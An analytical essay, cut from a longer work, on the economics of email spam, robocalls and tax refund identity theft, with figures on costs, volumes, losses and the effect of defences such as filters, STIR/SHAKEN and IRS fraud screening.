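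This made little difference at the large providers. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's address lists to see where the pharmacy emails ended up. About 7 in every 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through 131 in every 100,000.

At three cents per thousand messages sent, with 7 in 100,000 getting through, each message that reached a Gmail inbox cost about 44 cents. At $440 per thousand, that was well within the range for direct mail by post. For messages to Gmail users, the filter had reversed nearly all of the fall in cost that email had brought. The average cost across all recipients was certainly lower, because many smaller systems filtered badly or not at all.

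Filters also increased the number of attempts. If a filter blocks half of the messages that used to get through, a spammer whose messages are nearly free can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues name filtering as one reason spam volume grew. A rise in attempts can therefore be a sign that a defence is working.

### Sending limits and the price of a CAPTCHA

Internet providers and webmail companies also tried to stop spam from being sent. Many internet providers blocked home computers from connecting directly to outside mail servers. A new Storm worker first tested for such a block, and if it found one, it took no part in spam campaigns. Webmail companies capped the number of messages an account could send and closed accounts that attracted complaints. To stop spammers from opening more accounts, they made each new user solve a CAPTCHA, a picture of distorted letters that people could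 read but the software of the day mostly could not.

Spammers then paid people to read the letters. By 2010 a whole industry was doing this work, which let fraudsters delegate it cheaply. Advertisements in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand solutions. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009, and in 2010 it was often 75 cents, as recruiting shifted from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers of the cheapest services paid $1 or $2 per thousand. They usually got an answer within 20 seconds, and nearly nine in ten answers were correct.

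At $1 per thousand, a solved CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. If the webmail company closes each account after 20 messages, the CAPTCHAs cost 5 cents per thousand messages, not far from the price of sending through a botnet. If it closes each account after two messages, they cost 50 cents per thousand. CAPTCHAs were a weak barrier on their own, but they made tight sending limits expensive to get around.

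Researchers who bought from eight of these services also measured how output responded to price. One service let customers bid above its standard rate. At five in the afternoon, a busy time, it solved 8 CAPTCHAs a second for a bid of $2 per thousand. A few minutes later, it solved 18 a second for a bid of $5. The elasticity is ln(18 ÷ 8) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2), or about 0.89, which means output rose almost in proportion to price.

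The extra solutions probably came from moving the high bidder ahead of other customers in the queue. The researchers saw no sign that workers earned more when customers bid higher, and they concluded that the service kept the difference. So the 0.89 describes how quickly one buyer could get more work done on one afternoon, not how labour supply responds to pay. Wages are better evidence about labour supply. They fell by more than 90 per cent in three years while the market expanded, so a shortage of willing workers can't have limited spam.

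This history suggests some caution about how much AI delegation will cut spammers' costs. In 2010 they could already pay someone a fraction of a cent to do a simple task, so automating that kind of work would have saved them little. Automation could save more on long conversations with victims, which take hours of skilled labour.

### Botnet takedowns and pressure on banks

In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose machines controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two thirds overnight but was back near its old level within four or five months. In March 2011, a few months after a large pharmacy spam programme had closed, Microsoft and US marshals seized the control servers of the Rustock botnet. Spam's share of email declined for several years afterwards, but it is hard to credit either event with the decline because they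 came so close together and filters were improving at the same time.

The last defence targeted the spammers' revenue. Researchers ordered goods from shops that spam advertised and traced which bank received each payment. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts, handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

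Everything else in the business was easy to replace. A web address cost under a dollar, and thousands of hosting companies could supply a server on demand. The bottleneck was at the cash-out, because a bank account that could take card payments needed days or weeks of paperwork, and few banks knowingly accepted sellers who advertised through spam. When the researchers placed more orders four months later, some sellers had switched banks, but nearly always to another bank the study had already identified.

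Companies bought a product from the pharmacies and software sellers that were counterfeiting their brands, used the purchase to identify the seller's bank, and complained to Visa. Visa then warned the bank that it could be fined, and the bank had to investigate its customer, the seller (Krebs on Security, 2012). The parent company of a Latvian bank confirmed that it had dropped one such customer. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied this kind of pressure by following the banking relationships behind counterfeit medicines and software for two years.

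The sellers' payment processors evidently took the complaints seriously, because they worked to avoid them. According to McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, they built systems to recognise and refuse test purchases while letting real customers through, and they shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Virus Bulletin cautioned at the time that closing a few banks would not end spam, since much of it doesn't sell anything directly. Phishing emails that steal passwords, for example, don't require a merchant account.

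Nobody has a yearly series of spam losses, so volume is the only basis for estimating the detection lag. Spam passed half of all email in about 2003, and its share began to fall in about 2010. Several years before that decline, filters had already cut the spam that users of the large webmail services saw, without reducing the volume sent.

### Who writes spam since ChatGPT

Large language models made it nearly free to write a fluent email, but this barely lowers the cost of bulk spam. Suppose a spammer used to pay someone $100 for a good text and sent it to 350 million addresses. The writing added $0.0003 to the cost of a thousand messages, about 1 per cent of the three cents that the botnet costs. Such a small saving gives no reason to expect a large increase in spam.

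Spammers have nevertheless adopted AI quickly. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyse hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious messages from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written at least 51 per cent of the spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). It had written 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a transfer of money.

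Emails aren't labelled as human-written or AI-written, so the researchers had to estimate these shares. They assumed that people wrote practically all email before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and so counted any older message that a detector flagged as AI-written as a false positive. If a detector flags 2 in 100 old messages and 53 in 100 new ones, false positives at the old rate can't explain about 51 of the new flags. The researchers ran three detectors, also tested them on emails they had generated with language models, and based their estimate on the one with the fewest false positives. The 51 per cent figure is cautious because such a detector misses some AI text.

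The method assumes that human spammers' style stayed the same. If they had adopted better translation software, for example, their emails might have looked more like a chatbot's. The sample also contains only messages that Barracuda caught, and AI may be more common among those that got through. Still, Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the share rose steadily after the launch of ChatGPT, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. That pattern is difficult to explain without widespread use of AI.

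Reports often overstate the finding. Greenberg applies the 51 per cent to "all malicious and spam emails", although the share in business email compromise was little more than a quarter of that. KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, says 82 per cent of phishing emails involve language models, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, repeats the number. KnowBe4's figure covers a different type of email and came from a different method, so it isn't evidence that use of AI has grown since the Barracuda study.

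The AI-written messages had fewer mistakes and a more formal tone than the others, but their demands were no more urgent. "Our results show that attackers are primarily using AI to improve email quality", said Wei Hao, the study's lead author, in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). Some of the messages were reworded versions of one another, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Spammers had automated this rewording long before AI took it over. Storm produced its variants in 2008 with word lists and random slots.

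The study measured shares, so it can't show whether the total volume of spam rose, but figures from Kaspersky can help. In the company's annual reports for 2021 to 2024, spam's share of email stayed between 45 and 49 per cent, and in 2025 it was at the bottom of that range. There were about 95 spam messages for every 100 ordinary ones in 2022, when the share was nearly 49 per cent, and 82 in 2025.

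AI mostly replaced other ways of writing spam. If spammers had kept up their human-written output and added the AI-written messages on top, the volume of spam would have doubled, and its share of email would have risen to about 66 per cent, or 63 per cent if ordinary mail had also grown by 15 per cent. No increase close to that size occurred. The absolute number of spam messages may still have risen modestly, since total email traffic has probably grown. Kaspersky also counted 15 per cent more malicious and unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024, but only on its own customers' machines, and the number of customers may have changed.

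### Where AI could make email fraud more profitable

Victims reported losing about $2.8 billion to business email compromise in 2024, according to the FBI, roughly fourteen times Rao and Reiley's estimate of revenue for the entire spam trade. As of April 2025, the criminals behind it had been slower than bulk spammers to adopt AI. They send few messages and hope for a large transfer from each, so the cost of writing them was never much of an obstacle.

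That may have changed, because today's models are far better than those of early 2025. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that cheap voice cloning worried him more than text, and that he expected impersonation to become much more effective once attackers adopted it.

AI also reduces the work of tailoring each message to its recipient, which a person used to do by hand. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 participants. A program searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write a personalized message. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing emails, and it made no difference whether a human or a model had written the generic ones. So the gain came from the personal details, and fluent prose by itself added little.

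*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that fully automated emails drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, the same share as emails written by human experts. It estimates that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. This estimate concerns the attacker's costs and returns and does not forecast a 50-fold rise in losses. A click is also several steps short of a payment. In the Storm experiment, 10,522 visits to the shop led to 28 attempted purchases, or one in 376. Phishers surely succeed with a larger share of visitors because they need a password rather than a purchase, but they still have to get into an account and move the money out.

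Defenders can use the same models. In that study Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sorted 381 emails with 97.25 per cent accuracy and never mistook a legitimate message for phishing. The test was too small to show whether the model would work at scale. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 1 in 100, and a mail provider that lost that much genuine email would soon lose customers. Cloudflare, which filters email for businesses, uses language models for the narrower job of categorising malicious messages that its existing filters missed. The company then collects more examples of the common categories, such as phishing that imitates a sales pitch.

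## Robocalls: a steep rise, then a plateau

A robocall is a phone call dialed by a machine that plays a recorded or artificial voice. These machines, called autodialers, are older than spam, and the US Congress restricted their use in 1991. Robocalls became a mass nuisance only after internet telephony, which carries speech as data, let people call American phones cheaply from anywhere in the world. Josh Bercu, who heads the phone industry's call-tracing group, says in AARP's *How You Can Stop Illegal Robocalls* that internet telephony also made calling "cheap and easy for the bad guys."

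Internet telephony also made it easy to fake a caller's number, a practice called spoofing. The caller's equipment supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so a scammer could enter a tax office's number or one that looked local. This led more people to pick up and made it harder for investigators to find the caller.

The cost per call is a rough estimate because prices vary by contract and there is no public series. Rao and Reiley's comparison of advertising methods put telemarketing at $50 to $250 per thousand calls, or 5 to 25 cents each. Wholesale internet calls within the United States cost about a cent a minute. Illegal robocalls last less than 20 seconds on average, mostly because people hang up or let voicemail answer, according to the National Consumer Law Center and Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Scam Robocalls* (2022). Twenty seconds at a cent a minute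 comes to a third of a cent, or about $3.30 per thousand calls. At a profit of $50 a sale, a caller who once needed a sale from every 200 to 1,000 calls could break even on one in 15,000.

That is still about a hundred times the price of sending email through a botnet. It also leaves out the wages of the staff who, in many robocall operations, talk to the people who press a key to show interest.

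### Counting robocalls

The most widely cited count comes from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. Since June 2015 it has detected automatically dialled calls to its millions of users and used them to estimate a national total. Telecompetitor reported that the total reached a record 85.2 million calls a day in August 2016. The average for 2019 was about 160 million a day. YouMail began counting after calls had already become cheap, so its figures can't be used to measure how much the original fall in cost increased attempts.

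| Period | All robocalls | Scam calls only | Scam and telemarketing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.8bn | 17.7bn (37%) | |
| 2019 | 58.5bn | 25.8bn (44%) | |
| 2020 | 45.9bn | 21.1bn (46%) | |
| 2021 | 50.5bn | 21.2bn (42%) | |
| 2024 | 52.8bn | | 25.7bn (49%) |
| 2025 | 52.5bn | | nearly 30bn (57%) |
| January to July 2026 | 28.8bn | | |

The totals include lawful calls, such as prescription reminders and school closure notices. AARP, an American membership organisation for older people, mistakenly describes the totals for 2019 and 2025 as scam calls. The last two columns also measure different things, so the increase from 21.2 billion in 2021 to 25.7 billion in 2024 doesn't show that scam calls rose.

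*Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, counts scam and telemarketing calls together as unwanted calls throughout (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). These calls fell until late 2023, then rose from an average of 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the 2019 average. The total number of robocalls hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so lawful calls must have fallen as unwanted ones rose.

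Two other sources support the general picture. Truecaller, a Swedish company that also sells call blocking, counted 3.1 billion unwanted calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from 2.7 billion the year before. In a Pew Research Center survey, 31 per cent of American adults said they got at least one scam call a day. That implies at least 80 million calls a day, or about 30 billion a year, though live callers would have made some of them.

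Volumes have since fallen. In July 2026 Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls, of which 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). Unwanted calls were back at their 2024 level. The total for the preceding 12 months was 48.7 billion, 17 per cent below the 2019 total.

### Why complaints fell faster than calls

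The FTC publishes a second series, which counts complaints from the public about unwanted calls. Its *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) gives the counts for fiscal years ending 30 September. The totals include some complaints that didn't specify the type of call.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | About robocalls | About live callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01m | 3.43m | 1.10m |
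| 2022 | 3.05m | 1.84m | 0.89m |
| 2023 | 2.12m | 1.16m | 0.73m |
| 2024 | 2.09m | 1.10m | 0.76m |
| 2025 | 2.62m | 1.60m | 0.80m |

Robocall complaints to the FTC fell by 68 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while YouMail's count of robocalls rose by about 5 per cent. The difference is partly because YouMail includes calls that people rarely complain about, such as dentists' reminders. It also includes political, charitable and debt-collection calls if a machine dialled them, while the FTC leaves out complaints about such calls. The FTC's figures are therefore closer to a measure of unwanted calls than of robocalls, and unwanted calls did fall until late 2023.

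The calls can't have fallen by anything like 68 per cent, though, since by 2025 they were back above their 2019 level. People must also have become less likely to complain about each call. The FTC received about 68 complaints per million robocalls in 2021 and about 21 in 2024. Phones increasingly label calls as likely spam, and someone who ignores a labelled call has little reason to report it. Some people may have given up complaining. The mix of calls also changed, because authorities shut down many of the largest car-warranty operations, whose calls had been notorious.

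The two series do show the same recent changes in direction. Unwanted calls rose by 20 per cent in 2025 and complaints about robocalls by 46 per cent, and both jumped in July of that year, as TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* points out. Complaints are a reasonable sign of whether unwanted calls are rising or falling, but a poor measure of how much. The FTC's announcement of the 2025 figures states that "unwanted calls" remain about 48 per cent below their 2021 level, but that figure is the fall in complaints.

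### The forecast that nearly half of mobile calls would be scams

In September 2018 First Orion, a company that supplies call-screening technology to mobile carriers, predicted that 44.6 per cent of calls to American mobile phones would be scams by early 2019. It had analysed more than 50 billion calls over 18 months. By its count, scams had risen from 3.7 per cent of mobile calls in 2017 to 29.2 per cent in 2018, and it expected the rise to continue unless the industry adopted better call protection.

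First Orion forecast that scams would make up 44.6 per cent of all mobile calls in 2019, including those from friends and family. There is no independent count of all mobile calls that year, but a rough test using YouMail's figures suggests the forecast was too high. YouMail classed 44 per cent of the year's robocalls, or 25.8 billion, as scams, but that is a share of robocalls only. If those 25.8 billion had made up 44.6 per cent of all calls, Americans would have received fewer than 58 billion calls of any kind, and they received more robocalls than that.

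A more realistic assumption is an average of one ordinary call a day per American, or about 120 billion a year. Scam robocalls would then have made up about 14 per cent of all calls. For scams to reach 44.6 per cent of all calls, live scammers would have had to place another 97 billion, nearly four times the number of scam robocalls.

First Orion's starting figure has the same problem. If 17.7 billion scam robocalls were 29.2 per cent of all calls in 2018, only about 13 billion calls that year, or roughly 40 per person, were not robocalls. The company probably used a much broader definition of a scam call than YouMail did, or monitored phones that received unusually many scam calls.

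First Orion's forecast was right about the direction. YouMail's count of scam robocalls rose by 46 per cent between 2018 and 2019, not far from the 53 per cent increase in share that First Orion expected. In 2020 the count fell by 18 per cent, so extending First Orion's trend for another year would have got the direction wrong. Pandemic lockdowns, which closed call centres, are a likelier cause of the fall than the new rules requiring carriers to authenticate calls, which did not take effect until 2021.

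### How phone companies sign calls

Congress responded to the rise with the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019. It raised penalties, gave the authorities more time to pursue offenders, and required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, to make companies authenticate callers' numbers. They do this with STIR/SHAKEN, a four-step standard that the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes.

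1. A customer places a call, and the customer's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. The company adds a digital signature with one of three levels of trust. Full attestation means that it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. Partial attestation means that it knows only the customer. Gateway attestation means that it has verified neither, typically because the call came from another network.
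3. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and uses the level of trust, along with other signs, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The largest companies had to adopt the standard by 30 June 2021. Smaller ones had until 2022 or 2023, and so did gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the American network.

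The standard has two main weaknesses. Signatures can't travel over older, non-internet phone lines, so only about 45 per cent of call traffic was fully signed in early 2026, even though the large carriers had almost finished their part. Adoption is also incomplete. Murray and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the 9,242 phone companies in the FCC's database reported complete adoption in September 2025, down from 47 per cent a year earlier. The drop may partly reflect more honest reporting, because the FCC introduced a $10,000 penalty for false filings between the two counts.

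The other weakness is that a signature verifies the number but not the caller's intentions, so a swindler who obtains a real number can receive full attestation. The New Hampshire Attorney General's *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (2026) reports that this method is now common and that scammers can no longer easily spoof other people's numbers. The state attorneys general want the FCC to restrict access to real numbers. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls*, they also want phone companies to collect more information about high-risk customers, such as those who buy high-volume services.

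The Congressional Research Service reports that high-volume illegal robocalls fell 11 per cent from 2021 to 2022, a decline some credit to STIR/SHAKEN. It adds that STIR/SHAKEN's effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to isolate because call volumes vary so much anyway.

### Blocking calls and cutting off carriers

Carriers also block calls without relying on signatures. Since 2017 the FCC has allowed them to reject calls from numbers that should never place any, such as unassigned numbers and bank lines that only receive calls, and since December 2025 it has required them to do so. Carriers' software also looks for suspicious patterns, such as a burst of calls from one number.

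Robocallers avoid the pattern checks by changing numbers, much as spammers escaped blacklists by moving to botnets. The National Consumer Law Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center report that illegal callers often use each displayed number for no more than two calls. The 2025 campaigns offering pre-approved loans each used thousands of numbers, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, so blocking any one number achieved little.

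Regulators have therefore put more pressure on the companies that carry the calls. A call from abroad enters through a gateway provider and may pass through several American companies, each of which automatically sends it to the cheapest next carrier. Phone companies earn money on calls that people answer, so some have a reason not to question the calls they carry. An industry group traces a call to its source by asking each company, starting with the recipient's carrier, which company handed it the call. Companies must reply within 24 hours.

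The FCC can remove an uncooperative company from its Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other companies must refuse its calls. It cut off one company in 2022 and 14 in 2024, then 1,388 in August 2025 alone. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

Disconnection is a more credible threat than a fine. The FCC can't sue to collect its fines, so it has to refer unpaid ones to the Department of Justice. It referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. In 2024 the department reached a $10 million settlement with a company over billions of illegal robocalls, then suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it.

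It is hard to tell how much the removals of August 2025 reduced robocalls. Monthly robocalls fell 24 per cent from their peak in April 2025 to just under 3.8 billion in October, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). But the decline had begun months before the removals. By July 2026 volume had risen about 15 per cent from the October low, though still well below the peak. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a common pattern, in which calls drop after a crackdown and often rebound once robocallers find a way around it.

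### The growth of scam texts

STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover text messages, and the FCC has no equivalent of its Robocall Mitigation Database for companies that carry texts. The FCC's text-blocking rules don't cover internet messaging services such as WhatsApp and iMessage. Robokiller, another call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023. Robokiller's estimates ended when the company changed hands in 2024. Alex Quilici, YouMail's chief executive, told Murray and colleagues that his company doesn't really track texts, but that his "gut" feeling is that they are still increasing.

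Unwanted calls fell during the same two years, so some scammers probably switched from calls to texts. But switching can't account for most of the growth in texts unless scammers replaced each call with several messages. YouMail's figures imply about 1.8 billion scam calls a month in 2021, and replacing every one with a single text would explain only about 15 per cent of the 11.9 billion extra texts. There was also no sign of a matching fall in texts when calls rebounded in 2025.

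Some scammers now bypass the phone companies by using SMS blasters, portable devices that imitate a mobile phone mast and force nearby phones to connect to them. A blaster can send 100,000 texts an hour, and none of them pass through a carrier's filters.

### Losses by phone

The average phone scam loss reported to the FTC rose from $3,172 in the first half of 2024 to $3,690 in the first half of 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. It was $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). The average loss for text scams fell from $1,920 in the first half of 2024 to $1,452 in the first half of 2025.

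Murray and colleagues state that the total lost to phone scams rose by 16 per cent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. But the average loss rose by the same percentage and the number of reports rose by 9 per cent, which implies that total reported losses rose by about 27 per cent. The detection lag in this case therefore hadn't ended by mid-2025, four years after the first STIR/SHAKEN deadline. These figures include scams by live callers, so they can't show how much of the increase came from robocalls.

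Survey-based estimates of losses to phone scams are much higher than the roughly $400 million to $700 million a year that people reported to the FTC. Truecaller put losses at $10.5 billion in 2019, $19.7 billion in 2020 and $29.8 billion in 2021. Its estimates nearly tripled while YouMail's count of scam robocalls fell by 18 per cent. Losses per call may have risen, but such estimates also have a weakness that Florêncio and Herley identified in cybercrime surveys, where a few large answers can determine the total. AARP now cites a Truecaller figure of $25 billion a year.

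Reported losses also suggest that making calls even cheaper would not increase their number much. The New Hampshire Attorney General puts losses to scam robocalls and texts at nearly $2 billion in 2025. Spread over that year's nearly 30 billion unwanted robocalls, this is about 7 cents a call, some 20 times the estimated price of placing one. The comparison is crude, because some of the losses began with texts, many of the calls were only telemarketing, and most victims never file a report.

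The cost of staff and the difficulty of collecting the money are probably tighter limits. In June 2025 a US court sentenced a New Jersey man to more than six years in prison for his part in a scheme in which callers at an overseas call centre posed as government agents. He travelled along the East Coast to collect cash and gold from elderly victims. A gang that collects money this way can't rob more people in a day than its couriers can visit.

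### AI voices since the 2024 ruling

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law, so robocalls that use them are generally illegal without the recipient's prior consent. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the New Hampshire calls, had given them full attestation although the caller had spoofed the number. It agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

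That was a political deception, and there is little evidence about AI voices in robocalls made for profit. Authorities allege that a group called Royal Tiger cloned voices to impersonate officials, and Indian investigators arrested its suspected leader in June 2025. AARP reports that criminals still use AI voices to pose as Medicare and the tax authorities. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of the share of robocalls that use AI voices, comparable to Barracuda's estimate for spam. STIR/SHAKEN can't provide one because it checks only a call's routing data, not whether the voice is artificial.

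Robocalls fell from 52.8 billion in 2024 to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, while voice cloning became cheap and widely available. The lack of a surge is unsurprising, because robocalls already used recorded messages, and replacing a recording with a synthetic voice saves almost nothing per call.

As with email, AI could save far more on the wages of the people who talk to victims. A voice that imitates a grandchild might also persuade more people to pay. The average reported loss to phone scams rose by 25 per cent from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2026. More convincing voices may have contributed, but scammers were also using personal details from data breaches to choose their targets more carefully, and the loss figures don't separate the two effects.

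## Stolen tax refunds after electronic filing, and pandemic unemployment claims

Spammers and robocallers need strangers to respond, and very few do. A thief who claims someone else's tax refund only has to get a form past the automatic checks of an institution that expects to pay. In 2013, such thieves received about 19 cents of every dollar they claimed from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

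American employers withhold tax from wages during the year. Employees then file a tax return, and the IRS refunds anything they have overpaid. In 2012 it refunded $309.6 billion to 110.5 million taxpayers. Refund identity theft means filing a return in another person's name to collect a refund. It does not include taxpayers misreporting their own income.

### From a stolen number to cash

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Identity Theft* (2014) how the fraud worked within the tax calendar of the time.

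1. The thief obtained a real person's name, date of birth and Social Security number, which identifies each US taxpayer. Some thieves bought these details from other criminals, and some recruited employees in healthcare or education who could look them up.
2. In late January or February, before the real taxpayer had filed, the thief sent the IRS an electronic return. It listed invented wages and so much invented tax withheld that the IRS appeared to owe a refund.
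3. The IRS checked that the name matched the number, corrected obvious mistakes and ran the return through its fraud filters. For about 1 per cent of returns, it contacted employers to confirm the wages. It couldn't check the rest, because employers had until the end of March to submit the W-2, the form that states what an employee earned and how much tax the employer withheld.
4. The IRS sent the refund to a prepaid debit card, which can receive deposits like a bank account. In early 2014 refunds took an average of 9.6 days.
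5. The thief withdrew the cash or recruited others to do it. GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016) cites a fraudster who admitted to holding 200 prepaid cards and the details of more than 600 people.
6. The IRS began comparing W-2s with returns in July and could take a year or more to finish. Often the real taxpayer found out first, when the IRS's system rejected the genuine return as a duplicate.

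The safest identities to steal belonged to people who wouldn't file a tax return themselves. A postal inspector in Florida found that successful schemes used the identities of dead people and people on public assistance, according to Computerwoche's *Identity theft may cost IRS $21 billion over next five years*. One ring collected more than $2.5 million using the identities of Puerto Ricans and others. Most Puerto Ricans don't have to file a federal return, so there would usually be no second return to expose the theft.

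Electronic filing removed some of the work of stealing refunds, because filers no longer had to send a copy of their W-2. On paper, a thief had to forge one for each return. Forging a W-2 was never much of an obstacle to a determined criminal, but forging and mailing hundreds of them takes time.

Fast refunds probably mattered more. By 1 March 2012 the IRS had issued about half of that year's refunds, but it had hardly any verified W-2s to check the returns against. If it had waited for the W-2s, thieves could still have filed false returns easily but would have collected much less. The law didn't require the IRS to pay this fast, since it owes interest only when a refund arrives more than 45 days after the April filing deadline. But taxpayers expected their money quickly, and the IRS aimed to pay within 21 days.

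Nobody knows how much of the fraud electronic filing caused. GAO's *Identity Theft*, from November 2012, lists basic facts the IRS didn't know, including whether thieves filed electronically or on paper and how they received the money. Most individual returns were already electronic by 2005, six years before the first season for which auditors estimated the losses. Without earlier figures for attempts or for the cost of filing a false return, we can't estimate a cost elasticity from this case. It offers much better evidence about success rates and the detection lag.

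### The $21 billion forecast

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, published its forecast in *Billions of Dollars in Identity-Theft-Related Tax Refund Fraud Go Undetected* (2012). In the 2011 filing season, the IRS had caught 938,664 fraudulent returns that claimed $6.5 billion. Among the remaining returns, TIGTA found about 1.5 million that resembled confirmed thefts, with refunds of over $5.2 billion. It estimated that the IRS could pay thieves another $21 billion over the next five years.

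TIGTA's total was alarming, but TIGTA assumed that losses would average about $4.2 billion a year, below their current level of $5.2 billion. Five years at the current level comes to $26 billion, which is roughly TIGTA's figure before it subtracted an allowance for new filters. The IRS rejected the forecast because it expected its defences to improve.

By TIGTA's own method, losses fell much faster. They were $3.6 billion in the 2012 season, according to Government Executive's *Identity Theft Still Costs the IRS Billions* (2013). In a later audit, TIGTA estimated them at just over $1.6 billion in the 2014 season, down $523 million from the season before. The total for the first three years was therefore about $7.3 billion, compared with the $12.6 billion the forecast implied. If losses had stayed at the 2014 level for two more years, the five-year total would have been about $10.5 billion,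 half of what TIGTA predicted.

The IRS's own estimates are higher. GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2015) gives those for 2013, and GAO published those for 2014 a year later. The 2016 figures come from Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reviews IRS Efforts to Combat Tax-Related Identity Theft* (2018) and from a GAO report that Tax Notes also reproduced. The 2018 figures come from TIGTA.

| Year | Attempted | Blocked or recovered | Paid to thieves | Share of attempted dollars paid |
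|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $30.0bn | $24.2bn | $5.8bn | 19% |
| 2014 | $25.6bn | $22.5bn | up to $3.1bn | up to 12% |
| 2016 | at least $12.2bn | $10.6bn | $1.7bn to $2.3bn | 14% to 18% |
| 2018 | $6.1bn to $6.5bn | $6.0bn to $6.1bn | $0.09bn to $0.38bn | 1.5% to 6% |

Testing the forecast against these figures requires assumptions about 2012 and 2015. If losses in 2012 were between TIGTA's $3.6 billion and the $5.8 billion that the IRS estimated for 2013, and losses in 2015 were between those of 2014 and 2016, the total for 2012 to 2016 is between $15 billion and $20 billion.

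The forecast was too high by about 5 per cent on one count and by a factor of two on the other. It was much more wrong about the trend. TIGTA expected thieves to keep taking billions a year, but by 2018 they were receiving less than a tenth of the annual amount it had forecast. Part of the reason is that TIGTA published seven recommendations with the forecast, and the IRS agreed to act on them.

### Changes in how the IRS counts

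The yearly estimates look more precise than they are. The IRS first put the 2013 losses at $4.8 billion, then raised the figure to $5.2 billion and to $5.8 billion within two months in 2014. It raised the figure because it had added two groups of duplicate returns that it had left out and corrected some of its data on mismatched wages.

Those mismatches accounted for $3.0 billion of the $5.8 billion. The wages on a return may differ from the employer's records because of identity theft, a taxpayer's mistake or a taxpayer's lie. The IRS had to assume which mismatches were thefts, and when it tested other reasonable assumptions, the total rose or fell by billions of dollars. The estimate also omits thefts that left no duplicate return, no mismatch and no criminal investigation.

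The IRS changed its method for 2014, so GAO warns against comparing that year with 2013. The $3.1 billion is the top of a range that the IRS chose to report as its worst case. The IRS also had a narrower estimate of $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion, but GAO had no confidence in the calculation. The new method also left out refunds below certain amounts. TIGTA's series for the same two seasons fell by about a quarter, while the IRS's fell by nearly half. Losses probably declined in 2014, but by less than the table shows.

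The figures for blocked fraud have different faults. The IRS counted an electronic return rejected three times as three blocked thefts. It also counted returns from genuine taxpayers who had mistyped a Social Security number. TIGTA found that errors in valuing rejected returns had inflated one estimate of blocked fraud by almost $2.4 billion. Some of the apparent fall in attempts after 2014 may therefore come from better counting.

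News reports sometimes combine the two series. FCW's *IRS gets high marks for fraud and identity theft initiatives* (2020) presents TIGTA's $5.2 billion and the IRS's range of $90 million to $380 million as though one agency had measured both. It also wrongly dates the IRS range to 2019. Losses fell steeply within each series, so these errors don't change the conclusion that losses declined.

### Filters, deposit limits and identity checks

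In 2012 the IRS introduced filters to detect identity theft. They compare each return with the characteristics of known thefts, such as the pattern of wages and the taxpayer's filing history. If a filter flags a return, the IRS holds the refund and writes to the taxpayer, who must prove their identity. In its first year this process stopped 324,670 returns worth $2.2 billion, according to TIGTA.

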